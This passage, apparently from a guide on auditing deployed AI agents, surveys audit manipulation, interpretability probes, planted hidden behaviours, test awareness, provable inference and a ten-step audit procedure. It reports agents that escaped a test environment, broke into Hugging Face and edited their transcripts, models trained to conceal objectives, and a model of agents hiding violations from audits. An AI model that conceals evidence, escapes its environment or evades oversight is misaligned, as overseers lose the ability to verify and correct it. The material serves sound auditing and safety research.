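The problems so far can arise even if everyone is honest. A dishonest vendor that recognises an auditor's queries could also answer them differently from a customer's. Several theoretical papers examine how much an auditor can establish when this happens, mostly for simple decisions such as whether to interview an applicant.

An auditor whose only source is the vendor's own interface cannot detect altered answers that satisfy the fairness test, however many queries it sends, because those answers can look exactly like a fair system's. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves this. More tests reduce the role of chance, as in the 3/n bound, but they do not make such answers detectable.

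Altering very few answers can be enough to mislead an audit. In an example from *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), an audit covers 400 applicants, 200 in each group, so changing one decision shifts a group's selection rate by half a percentage point. Two altered answers can therefore hide a gap between the groups' selection rates that is one percentage point above the permitted maximum.

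To catch the vendor, the auditor needs to know independently what some of the answers should have been. If the auditor reliably checks k randomly chosen answers, the chance of finding at least one of the two altered ones is about 1 − (1 − 2/400)ᵏ, which is 22% for 50 checks and 39% for 100. Larger manipulations are easier to find. Hiding ten points takes 20 altered answers, and 50 checks would find at least one of them 92% of the time.

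*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) states more generally that, after any set of queries, many different models could have given the same answers, so the auditor can guarantee a selection rate only if that rate is nearly the same in all of them. This framework assumes that the vendor cannot later give a different answer to the same query. That assumption is hard to apply to a language model, whose answers may vary between runs even if the vendor is honest.

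These results describe the worst case and are not evidence that vendors cheat, but they show that the auditor needs information from outside the interface under test. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) assumes that the vendor can recognise every audit query, and it also treats the auditor's prior knowledge as essential.

An internal auditor often has such information. The hiring agent's real rejections pass through the company's own mail server, so the auditor can compare them with the agent's answers in the test. If the agent selects 40% of women in the test but only 28% of women with similar applications in real use, the vendor needs to explain the difference. O'Neil's preference for historical data is especially sound here, because a vendor cannot alter past decisions recorded in the company's own systems.

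## What does access to the model's internals and development records add?

An auditor who can only test an agent from outside can't rule out rare failures or say what caused a decision. Access to the model's internals (white-box access) helps with both, though less than its advocates might expect. A deployer's auditor can rarely get that access. Code, training data and internal test results are easier to obtain and often more useful.

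### What an auditor can do with the weights

A language model converts the text it receives into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces an answer. The activations contain information that never appears in the answer, but people can't easily read them, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains. An auditor with white-box access can record the activations and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from them alone.

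Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 applications from people whose race is known through the hiring agent's model. If a good probe of the model's internals can't predict race better than chance, the model probably holds no usable information about race and is unlikely to discriminate by it. Casper and colleagues make this argument about a chatbot that might flatter users according to their politics. An auditor limited to queries could only report finding no such flattery, while a failed probe is some evidence that the model can't tell the users' politics apart.

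A probe can show that a model represents an applicant's race, but not that race affected the decision, because the model may still have decided on her experience. Henry (2026) says in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that his own probes detect concepts, not intent. He also cites an experiment in which researchers reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, although they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. A provider controls its model's training, so an auditor should not tell it in advance which probes the audit will use.

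Gradients help auditors search for failures because they can show how a small change to the input would alter the result. To test whether a supplier could extract the purchasing agent's price limit, an auditor can use software that estimates which changes to the supplier's message would make disclosure most likely, tries the best candidates and repeats. This replaces guessing at thousands of wordings, and it often produces gibberish messages that no human tester would have thought of. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from gradient searches on open models, so an auditor can use part of this method without the provider's help.

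The third technique is to retrain a copy of the model. Safety training can hide an ability without removing it, and Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which retraining on a few harmful examples undid most of its effect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that most methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appeared only to hide it. If a provider claims that its hiring model can no longer infer age, an auditor could retrain a copy on a few dozen examples and see whether the ability returns. This would show what the model could do after a later update rather than what it does today.

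### Finding and removing race and sex in a hiring model

Karvonen and Marks reduced the hiring bias described earlier by editing the model's activations, using the same method for race and sex.

1. Run the model on synthetic applications that signal one race or the other, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. After some rescaling, the result is a direction, u, along which the two groups differ.
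3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction, b.
4. When a real application comes in, move its activation v to the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u measures how far the activation lies along the direction. If the midpoint is 2, the edit subtracts 3 when one applicant's value is 5 and adds 3 when another's is −1, so both end up at 2. The rest of the activation stays the same. The software repeats the edit for every piece of text at every layer of the model.

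The researchers tried this on four open models. Adding a description of Meta's culture to the prompt widened Mistral Small 24B's gap between Black and White applicants from about 2 percentage points to 11. The edit usually brought the gaps below 1 point. It also worked when a college affiliation was the only sign of an applicant's race, even though the direction came from a separate set of synthetic applications.

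The side effects were small for two models and noticeable for the others. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, with the largest drop in Gemma-3 12B. In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. A cruder edit, which removed the direction altogether, severely damaged the Gemma-3 models.

An auditor could use the same edit to investigate the cause of a gap between groups, by running last year's applications with and without the edit. This test gives better evidence than the model's written reasoning. If the edit removes the gap, the model was probably relying on race or something closely linked to it. If the gap stays, the auditor should look for another cause, such as a requirement that fewer applicants in one group meet.

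The experiments covered only Black and White applicants and only men and women, so they did not test for bias based on age, disability or pregnancy. They also mostly lacked detailed job descriptions. An earlier attempt by other researchers removed only about half of the racial bias and carried over poorly to differently worded prompts. A company that relies on such an edit should test it with its own prompts and vacancies.

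### Searching for a planted flaw

Karvonen and Marks knew which bias they were looking for, but auditors often don't know what flaw a model has. Researchers therefore also run auditing games, in which they plant a flaw in a model and ask others to find it. In the best-known game, published by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues in 2025, the model had learned to pursue high scores from its training process in unintended ways, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

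That is encouraging, but with only four teams the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. In another game from 2025, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. The two games used different models and flaws, so comparing them does not show how much the access contributed. Researchers also cannot repeat a game with the same people once they know the answer.

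AuditBench uses an AI investigator instead of people, which makes audits easy to repeat. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, chatted with each model, used one extra tool or set of tools at a time, and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

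| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that wrote the openings of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| A helper that made the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that gave the target raw text to continue | 58.0% |
| Edited activations meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on the models given the stronger training against confession.

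The investigator was part of the problem. In models that faked solutions to programming tests, one white-box tool pointed to activity related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about code. The honesty edit made models admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed the false leads. A stronger model or an experienced person might use the same evidence better. The planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. All the main results come from one base model.

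Several models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally, much as a purchasing agent might favour one supplier. No white-box tool helped to find this. When a helper made two of these models write the user's side of a conversation, they generated users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how each model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs with one model and 14 of 16 with the other. The name of a purchasing agent's favoured supplier might turn up in the same way.

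Such tools count as black-box, but they need more than a chat window. The auditor has to control the exact text that reaches the model, including whose turn it is, and a finished agent may not allow this. An auditor should ask for this control before asking for the weights, because it is a much smaller request.

### Turning activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method for making activations readable. The method trains two copies of a model together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

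The descriptions can include information that does not appear in the model's output. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used them to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The descriptions can also include a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from context. If auditors applied the method to the hiring agent, it might reveal that the model had inferred an applicant's sex from a CV without a name. On an automated auditing benchmark, investigators using this method did better than those using the comparison methods.

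The training does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. An auditor should likewise treat a description as a lead to check.

Editing activations can also show whether a test result depends on the model recognising the test. Henry describes an example from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but said in more than 80% of them that it suspected a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signs of this suspicion, most edits led to misbehaviour in 0% to 5% of cases, and some led to rates of up to 8% or 9%. Random edits had no such effect. Someone relying on the ordinary test would have reported no misbehaviour. However, even the highest rate was no worse than the previous model's, which was about 11%, and Anthropic thought that recognising a test had mainly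 reminded the model of its principles.

Anthropic has recently prioritised this kind of work over fully explaining how models function. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that the company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but does not yet consider them reliable enough as a primary line of defence.

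*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), which covers monitoring more broadly, says that many techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. If the companies that own the models don't rely mainly on interpretability tools, an auditor should not clear a hiring agent just because a probe found nothing.

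### Code, training data and people

Outside-the-box access, which includes development records such as training data, would have made AuditBench much easier. For half of its models, the researchers planted the behaviour by training on 40,000 documents that described it. Anyone who had read a few of those documents would have known what the behaviour was. Without them, the investigator missed it in almost half of its runs even on the easiest models.

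Real training data are larger and rarely show the flaw so plainly, but they can still help an auditor decide where to look. Casper and colleagues give the example of a system that may have learned biases from the unrepresentative group of people whose ratings it was trained on. If a vendor tuned the hiring agent on the judgments of 12 recruiters who all worked in finance, an auditor would test its warehouse decisions first. With the provider's internal test results, the auditor can focus on cases the provider didn't try. Earlier versions of the model and the data used to correct a fault help an auditor judge whether the correction worked.

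The most useful evidence for an internal auditor is often in the company's own records. Suppose the impact ratio for finance jobs fell from 0.85 to 0.72 in March. An email shows that recruiters had complained about too many interviews, and that the head of HR responded by raising the pass mark from 5 to 6. The model had not changed, so a study of its activations would not have found the cause. Many of the failures described earlier were also in ordinary code, such as a currency check that did not convert pounds, or in people's decisions.

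These records have gaps too. An email can show why someone raised the pass mark, but not why the model gave a particular applicant 5.4. Staff may also remember events in a way that suits them, so the auditor should compare what they say with dated documents.

### Why providers keep the weights

A deployer's auditor usually can't get the model's weights because the deployer doesn't have them. A company may buy its hiring agent from a vendor that rents the model from an AI developer. The vendor then can't supply the weights either, whatever its contract with the customer says.

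Developers have a serious reason to refuse auditors this access. Anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model, sell it or remove its safety training, and the developer could not take the copy back. Training data and methods are also trade secrets. Specialist auditors and the secure equipment they would need cost money.

Some researchers also doubt that stronger access is always necessary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, and that this carries fewer risks than stronger forms. Black-box access works for any kind of model and lets the auditor see how the system would actually behave. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs stronger access. AuditBench supports part of this view, since its best tools did not read activations.

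In response to security concerns, Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor can study a model without being able to copy it. On trade secrets, they cite financial auditors, who handle confidential information under non-disclosure terms, professional standards and conflict-of-interest rules. A developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to recruit them. However, the researchers acknowledge that without outside legal rules, it is unclear whether developers could hold visiting auditors to confidentiality as effectively as they hold employees to it.

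The objections are persuasive against giving every customer the model's weights, but much weaker against letting a few qualified auditors examine the model under supervision. The cost is also easier to justify if 500 customers can use the results of one examination, provided the auditors report which version they examined and what they could see.

### Substitutes for the weights

The easiest substitute to obtain is the vendor's own test report. An auditor can use it to see which failures the vendor looked for, but the vendor chose the cases, the instructions and the results to include. The auditor should ask for the individual test cases and answers, since a summary figure such as "98% accurate" can't be rerun. The auditor should then rerun a sample on the company's version of the agent and check whether the results match.

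Auditors get better evidence from supervised access, in which they visit the developer's premises much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. They can use the full range of white-box methods in a secure room there, but travel and supervision make frequent visits expensive.

Remote access is more practical for repeated tests. Casper and colleagues describe an interface through which auditors could run any analysis on the model without downloading it. In one version, the auditors develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, and the developer then runs them on the real ones. Deciding what the interface may return is difficult because some combinations of internal numbers would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests. Without one, a developer could cite security to refuse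 any inconvenient test.

A secure enclave, a protected area of a processor, could reduce how much the developer and the auditor need to trust each other. It shields data and programs from the machine's operator and can issue a signed statement of which program it ran. The developer could load the model's weights and the auditor could load a confidential set of test applications, and only the agreed results would come out. The auditor would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and confirm that the weights in the enclave belong to the model the company uses. Enclaves have also had security flaws.

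Cryptographic proofs can show which model the company uses. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a prototype called FlashProve. The provider first makes a commitment that fixes the model's identity, and can then prove that this model produced a given response. The proof, a zkSNARK, can convince a customer without disclosing the model's weights. The method would detect a reseller that substituted a cheaper model, or an attacker who altered the response on its way to the customer.

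The proofs are still expensive. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. If the model's work on a negotiation costs €0.20 and the price rose in proportion, proofs would cost roughly €280,000 to €380,000 for all 20,000 negotiations in a year, or about €2,800 to €3,800 for 200 of them. A company could ask for proofs of a random sample, chosen after the responses arrive so that the provider can't use the right model only for the sampled negotiations.

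A valid proof does not show whether the response was fair or sensible. It also does not cover the harness, which could have given the committed model a false supplier price.

### Evidence that someone could have altered

Even extensive access is of limited use if the material is unreliable. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written and done, according to Henry's account of METR's report. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either.

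The agents had looked for ways to edit or delete their transcripts because they believed a program would score them. METR found that agents had successfully altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. These alterations were all small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones. The investigators' on-site access therefore did not ensure that the records were trustworthy.

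A deployer's auditor should ask who, including the agent, could have changed each log, test result or training file before the visit. Copies that the agent could not reach are the best check. If none exist, a hash stored with an outside party can at least reveal changes made after the hash was recorded.

The same doubt applies to weights, because a provider could let auditors examine a well-behaved model and serve customers a different one. A cryptographic commitment to the weights would be stronger evidence that the models are the same than a comparison of their answers. The auditors would check that the model they examine matches the commitment, and the company using the agent would ask for proofs that the same model produced a sample of the agent's responses.

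## How does an internal auditor examine an agent, step by step?

An internal auditor can examine an agent in ten steps, using mainly the company's own records and a test copy of the agent. The idea of a fixed sequence for auditing AI from inside a company comes largely from *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020). That paper, written by a team almost all at Google, is for companies that build AI systems and audit them before launch. An auditor at a company that already uses an agent can rely much more on records of real decisions.

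The table lists what each step produces and an example of a finding, which is a gap between what the rules require and what the auditor discovers.

| Step | Evidence it yields | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find and rank the agents | A list of agents with owners and risk scores | An agent with signing rights that nobody listed |
| 2. Read the authority limit | The limit that applied on each day of the year | The policy and the agent's instructions give different limits |
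| 3. Trace one decision | The path from goal to contract, with a record for each stage | The approved price differs from the signed price |
| 4. Test where the limit is enforced | The harness's response to requests beyond the limit | The harness signs for £48,000 |
| 5. Match the log with outside records | Entries that appear on only one side | A contract missing from the log |
| 6. Re-perform decisions | The auditor's own verdict on each one | A contract that needed approval and had none |
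| 7. Run prepared cases on a copy | Behaviour in situations that last year's records may not contain | The agent confirms its price limit to a supplier |
| 8. Check changes | Differences from the version last audited | A new model version that nobody tested |
| 9. Test the stop procedure | The time it took, and whatever kept running | A contract signed after the stop |
| 10. Report | A verdict on each claim | Last year's finding is still uncorrected |

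An auditor with only a week should read the limit, match the records and re-perform decisions, because these steps show what the agent agreed with suppliers or decided about applicants.

### Finding and ranking the agents

The auditor starts with the company's inventory of agents, but also has to look for agents missing from it. The auditor can search the list of accounts that can sign contracts or send email, invoices from AI vendors, and the access keys employees have created for language models. This might uncover, for example, an agent that a warehouse manager connected to the ordering system in April. IDC (2026), a market research firm, warns that there is often no record of what an agent did, and found that 60% of security leaders lack basic means of containing agents.

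The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published in September for public bodies, ranks risks by scoring each from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiplying the two scores. A likelihood of 1 means a chance below 5%, 3 means 20% to 50%, and 5 means above 80%. An auditor might give the hiring agent 3 × 4 = 12 for unjustified differences between groups, the purchasing agent 3 × 3 = 9 for unauthorised contracts, and a room-booking agent 5 × 1 = 5 for double bookings.

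The product can be misleading because an agent with a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe would score 5, the same as the room-booking agent. The auditor should therefore examine any agent with an impact of 4 or 5, whatever its total. The likelihood also depends on the period. A fault that occurs in one negotiation out of a thousand is almost certain to occur over a year of 20,000 negotiations, so its likelihood for the year is 5.

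### Following one contract from start to finish

The auditor first collects every version of the authority limit that applied during the year from the purchasing policy, the agent's instructions and the harness settings, and compares them. Suppose the policy and the harness allow payment terms of 30 to 60 days, but the instructions still allow 90 days for important suppliers. This is a minor finding because the harness would block any contract with 90-day terms, though the agent could still waste days negotiating one. For the hiring agent, the auditor compares the written grounds for rejection with the instructions and the pass mark in the software.

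The next step is to trace a single decision. The stretch film contract from June is a good choice because the buyer disputes it. The auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Open the contract in the e-signature service. It is for €58,000 and dates from 15:20 on 9 June.
2. Find the approval in the finance department's system. The buyer approved €54,000 at 14:02.
3. Read the messages between those times on the mail server. At 14:40 the supplier added €4,000 for delivery, and the agent accepted.
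4. Read the agent's log. It shows a refused request to sign, then a successful one with the buyer's approval attached.
5. Ask an engineer to show the code for this check. It confirms that an approval exists but never compares the prices.

The auditor now has a violation and its cause without having asked the model for an explanation, which can be unreliable. *Oversight is Not Compliance* examined pricing agents that kept private notes, wrote public justifications and filled in a structured disclosure. The structured disclosure was the most informative of the three, but none reliably revealed the agent's strategy.

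If several agents share the work, the auditor will need more than one log. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that the reasoning behind a decision can be spread across the agents, with no single log containing all of it. Before reading any log, the auditor should draw the decision's path from agent to agent and ask which system recorded each handover.

### Is the limit in the software or only in the prompt?

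To test how the harness handles a request to sign for €60,000, the auditor should have an engineer call the signing tool directly from a test script, on a copy that cannot reach real suppliers. This bypasses the model. If the auditor asked the purchasing agent to sign, the model might decline before the harness had anything to check.

The most useful requests lie just inside or outside the limit:

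- €50,000.00, which the harness should sign, and €50,000.01, which it should refuse;
- £48,000, which is worth more than €50,000;
- payment after 29 days and after 61 days;
- an amendment that raises a €44,000 contract to €52,000;
- a second contract with the same supplier for the same goods;
- two requests sent in the same second, each of which would be within the limit on its own.

The last request matters because the harness might check both contracts before it records either. If the harness signs anything it should have refused, the auditor has found a flaw in the control's design. The auditor can also switch off the check in the copy and see how often the model stays within the limit without it. If the model usually does, it is a useful second safeguard, but it does not replace the check.

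The auditor also needs a list of everyone who can change the check. An engineer switched it off for nine days in March. If the engineer could do so again without a second person's agreement, that is a separate finding. KPMG's *The agentic opportunity* (2026) recommends appointing "entitlement gatekeepers" for agents, presumably people who decide which permissions each agent gets.

For the hiring agent, the auditor can send scores of 5.99 and 6.00 to the code that compares them with the pass mark. If the model applies the pass mark instead of code, the company should know that before telling anyone the pass mark is fixed.

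### Matching the log in both directions

The auditor then compares the agent's log with an independent record, which for contracts is the e-signature service's register. Suppose the register holds 6,012 contracts signed from the agent's account this year, the log holds 6,007 signatures, and 6,004 reference numbers appear in both. Eight contracts are then missing from the log and three logged signatures are missing from the register, which makes 11 discrepancies even though the totals differ by only five.

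The auditor looks up each contract from the register in the log and finds eight that the log omits. Five date from a two-hour logging failure in August, and a buyer signed two others from the agent's account. Nobody can explain the eighth. The auditor then looks up each logged signature in the register and finds three without a contract. Two are failed attempts that the harness recorded as successes, and one is a duplicate. An auditor who checked only whether every log entry had a contract would have missed the eight omissions, which are the more serious problem.

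A discrepancy can still be a finding after it has been explained. If nobody noticed the logging failure until the audit, the company needs an alarm for such failures. The auditor should also compare the supplier, price and payment term in the 6,004 matching entries, since the price can be wrong even when the reference number matches.

The register can also miss contracts, because an agent may be able to form one by writing "we accept" in an email. Such a deal would never reach the signing tool, so the harness would not check it. The auditor can look for these deals by matching suppliers' invoices with the register and investigating every invoice that has no contract there.

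For the hiring agent, the auditor compares the applicant system, the agent's log and the mail server. Anyone who is in the applicant system but not in the log never received a decision. For example, the agent may have skipped 140 scanned CVs it couldn't open. Those applicants wouldn't appear in any count of rejections.

### Re-performing decisions

For rules that a computer can check, the auditor doesn't need a sample. A short script can recalculate every contract in the register, including currency conversions and totals for related purchases. The auditor should write the script from the policy, because copying the harness's code would also copy its mistakes.

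Suppose the script finds that 31 contracts and amendments needed a buyer's approval between April and June, and that 28 had a matching approval. The exceptions are the stretch film contract and the second and third contracts for barcode scanners. One exception would contradict the company's claim, but the auditor should list all three because they have two causes. The missing price comparison caused the first, and the failure to add up related contracts caused the other two.

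A person has to judge whether the agent negotiated sensibly, so the auditor has to take a sample. An experienced buyer could read the request, the competing quotes and the messages from 60 randomly chosen negotiations, then decide whether to accept the supplier's last offer without seeing the outcome. A second buyer could judge the cases where the first disagrees with the agent, since people also disagree with one another. Even if the buyers found no errors in the 60 cases, the failure rate could still be as high as 5% by the 3/n bound.

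The auditor may also choose cases because they look risky, such as contracts from the nine days in March or the first weeks after a change of model. The auditor should report these separately, as with difficult test cases. Rerunning the agent on an old negotiation can't replace either sample, because the model may repeat its mistake.

For the hiring agent, a script can check each score against the pass mark and calculate impact ratios for each position. Recruiters who haven't seen the scores can judge a sample of rejected applications.

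### Running prepared cases on an isolated copy

Last year's records may not contain the situations that worry the auditor most, so the auditor also needs to invent some. The auditor should run the cases on a copy of the agent that has the same model version, instructions and tools as the working one. Before the first case, the auditor should try to send an email from the copy to a private address and confirm that it never arrives. A cybersecurity test that was connected to the internet by mistake has already led to break-ins at real companies.

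The auditor writes down the right response to each case beforehand:

| Case | Right response |
|---|---|
| The supplier's lowest price is above the budget | End the negotiation or ask a buyer |
| The company register lists the supplier as dissolved | Stop and alert a buyer |
| The supplier writes, "I assume your limit is €50,000?" | Neither confirm nor deny |
| The supplier switches from an annual to a quarterly price | Notice and compare like with like |
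| A manager lowers the ceiling halfway through | Apply the new ceiling |

The team that runs the agent shouldn't see the cases in advance. The auditor should run each case several times, with the acceptable number of failures agreed beforehand. That number might be zero for cases that test whether the agent reveals the limit.

Test cases for the hiring agent could include a strong CV with a two-column layout, the same CV under different names, and a request for a disability adjustment, which the agent should pass to a recruiter.

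### Changes since the last audit, and the stop procedure

The auditor compares the working agent with the version from the last audit, then checks the differences against the change history. Suppose the history lists 14 changes, but the auditor finds a fifteenth, a new instruction to close deals quickly before the end of the quarter. The auditor reports the missing entry as a finding even if the instruction did no harm.

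This comparison cannot reveal a change that someone later reversed. The harness check was on at both audits but was off for nine days in between. To find such gaps, the auditor needs the system's record of who changed the settings and when.

The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* lists an update to the underlying model as one occasion for a team to reassess its risks, so the auditor can ask for the results of tests run after each update. If the provider changed the model in May and nobody repeated the tests until October, the company had no current evidence about the agent for five months.

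A UK government testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, includes a check that people can override or interrupt an agent. Testing the stop procedure is most informative at an awkward time, so the auditor could have a test copy of the agent send an offer at 17:35 on a Friday and ask the owner to stop the agent at 17:40. At 18:05 the auditor, acting as the supplier, accepts the offer. If the harness then signs the contract automatically, the stop procedure has halted the model without preventing the contract.

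The auditor should also check the copy on Monday, because a scheduled task may have restarted it overnight. Rejections from the hiring agent that were already in the mail queue may still go out.

### Testing the people who approve

The purchasing policy requires a buyer to approve larger contracts, and a company might also have a recruiter approve the hiring agent's rejections. The auditor has to test these approvals like any other control. An experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), suggests that such approvals can fail badly.

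The researchers recruited 575 people online, most with little experience of hiring, and used data from 528 of them. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates for a job. Two were White, and two others, equally qualified, were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate's CV was for a different occupation. Each participant did one round without AI and three with recommendations from a simulated AI, whose bias the researchers controlled.

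Because participants had to choose three people, they usually picked two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often they favoured White candidates for well-paid jobs, according to the researchers' statistical model of 1,526 rounds.

| The AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
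| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Only the other group | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants reproduced its preferences almost exactly. They resisted extreme bias slightly, but far too little to correct it. Results for low-paid jobs were similar. Hiring experience made no significant difference, and even people who thought the recommendations were poor often followed them.

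Participants also picked the candidate from the wrong occupation in 345 of 2,300 rounds (15%), which the researchers excluded. Including such a candidate is close to planting an error, but the AI never recommended him, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would have chosen him on its advice.

The participants weren't professional recruiters, had nothing at stake and worked under a strict time limit, so the exact percentages may not apply to a real HR department. By contrast, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters on a real recruitment platform who searched for candidates themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and that more deliberation led to fairer results. The two studies are compatible if people judge reasonably well on their own but defer to a recommendation once they have seen it.

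An auditor can measure this with four tests. Suppose a recruiter reviews 400 of the hiring agent's rejections a day, or 4,000 in two weeks.

To test whether the recruiter catches the system's errors, the auditor adds 30 invented applicants who meet every requirement but whom the system marks for rejection. If the recruiter overturns 18 of these rejections, the catch rate is 60%, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 41% to 77%. The recruiter should know that such tests take place but not which cases are invented. The test works less well for the buyer, who sees about 31 contracts a quarter and would notice 30 extra ones. The auditor could plant three or four instead and rely more on comparing the buyer's approvals with the signed contracts.

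**Override rates.** An override rate of 1% could mean that the agent is excellent or that the recruiter barely checks its decisions. To tell which, the auditor needs the agent's error rate from the blind sample. If 5% of its 4,000 rejections are wrong, 200 needed correcting. The recruiter overrode 40, so she corrected at most a fifth of the errors. A high override rate doesn't prove careful work either, since a recruiter could reverse every rejection without reviewing any and still catch every planted error.

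The auditor checks how long the recruiter spends on each case. If she typically approves a rejection six seconds after opening it, she hasn't read the CV. A long time is weaker evidence that she has, because she may have left the window open during lunch.

The recruiter decides a random tenth of cases before seeing the agent's recommendation. If she rejects 60% of those applicants on her own but approves 99% of the agent's rejections, the auditor should compare similar applications to see how much the recommendation influences her.

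None of these tests would reliably reveal a group bias like the one in the experiment, where each individual choice looked reasonable. To find such a bias, the auditor has to compare both the agent's recommendations and the final decisions after human review across groups.

*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) uses a theoretical model of regulators to show that AI monitoring can overwhelm human reviewers, so false alarms matter as much as the number of violations the software detects. If a monitor flags 300 contracts a day and 290 are harmless, the buyer will probably start clicking through all of them without checking them.

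### Why more audits may not deter an agent that can hide evidence

Companies often hope that frequent checks will also discourage violations. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026), an October working paper by two economists, explains why this may fail. In their model, an agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and decides how much to conceal the unauthorised one. In simplified form, breaking the rules pays if

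g − c > p × d × S

where g is the agent's gain, c the cost of concealment, p the probability of an audit, d the probability that an audit detects the violation despite the concealment, and S the penalty. To deter the agent, p must therefore be at least (g − c) / (d × S) for whichever method of concealment makes this figure highest. The following invented numbers use a gain of 10 and a penalty of 100.

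| What the agent can do | c | d | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to hide the violation | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| Edit the log, leaving some traces | 4 | 0.1 | 60% |
| Erase all the evidence | 4 | 0 | No rate is enough |

In the model, more frequent audits can also catch a smaller share of violations if the agent can edit the log but not erase it. At an audit rate of 4%, editing isn't worthwhile for the agent, so the company catches 4% of violations. At 10%, the agent edits the log, and the company catches only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). The higher rate would deter agents with less to gain, but those that still break the rules would hide it better. An auditor who doubled the number of audits and saw fewer violations could not tell whether agents were committing fewer or hiding them better.

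A larger penalty helps only if some evidence survives. Raising it to 1,000 reduces the first two rates in the table to 1% and 6%, but doesn't change the third. Rare audits also fail, whatever the penalty, if the agent can learn beforehand which cases the auditor will examine. The auditor should therefore draw the sample after the agent has made its decisions, from records the agent cannot alter.

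Gans and Holden apply the model to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In their reading, the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it. The problems were that the agents could lose no more than the credit for a task, and that the grader's method was fixed in advance, which made it worth the agents' while to investigate it. Many tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and stopping earned nothing, so an unauthorised attempt could leave the agents no worse off. A company creates a similar incentive if it judges a purchasing agent only by the number of deals it closes. Counting a justified refusal as a success would reduce that incentive.

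Nordqvist (2026) stresses in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that Gans and Holden's paper predicts behaviour under certain assumptions and does not measure how often real agents behave this way. Gans and Holden assume that the agent understands the odds and acts on them, though they acknowledge that a stated penalty may not change its choices. They also assume that whoever sets the penalty writes the agent's training objective, which a deployer normally cannot do. Audits won't deter a purchasing agent that knows nothing about them, but they might deter the engineers and buyers who run it, and the model's lesson about evidence applies to those people too.

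### Reporting, including what nobody could decide

The report should give a verdict on each claim the auditor tested. For the purchasing agent, part of it might look like this:

| Claim | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer approved every contract and amendment that needed approval from April to June | Contradicted | 3 of 31 lacked a matching approval, and the approval records are complete |
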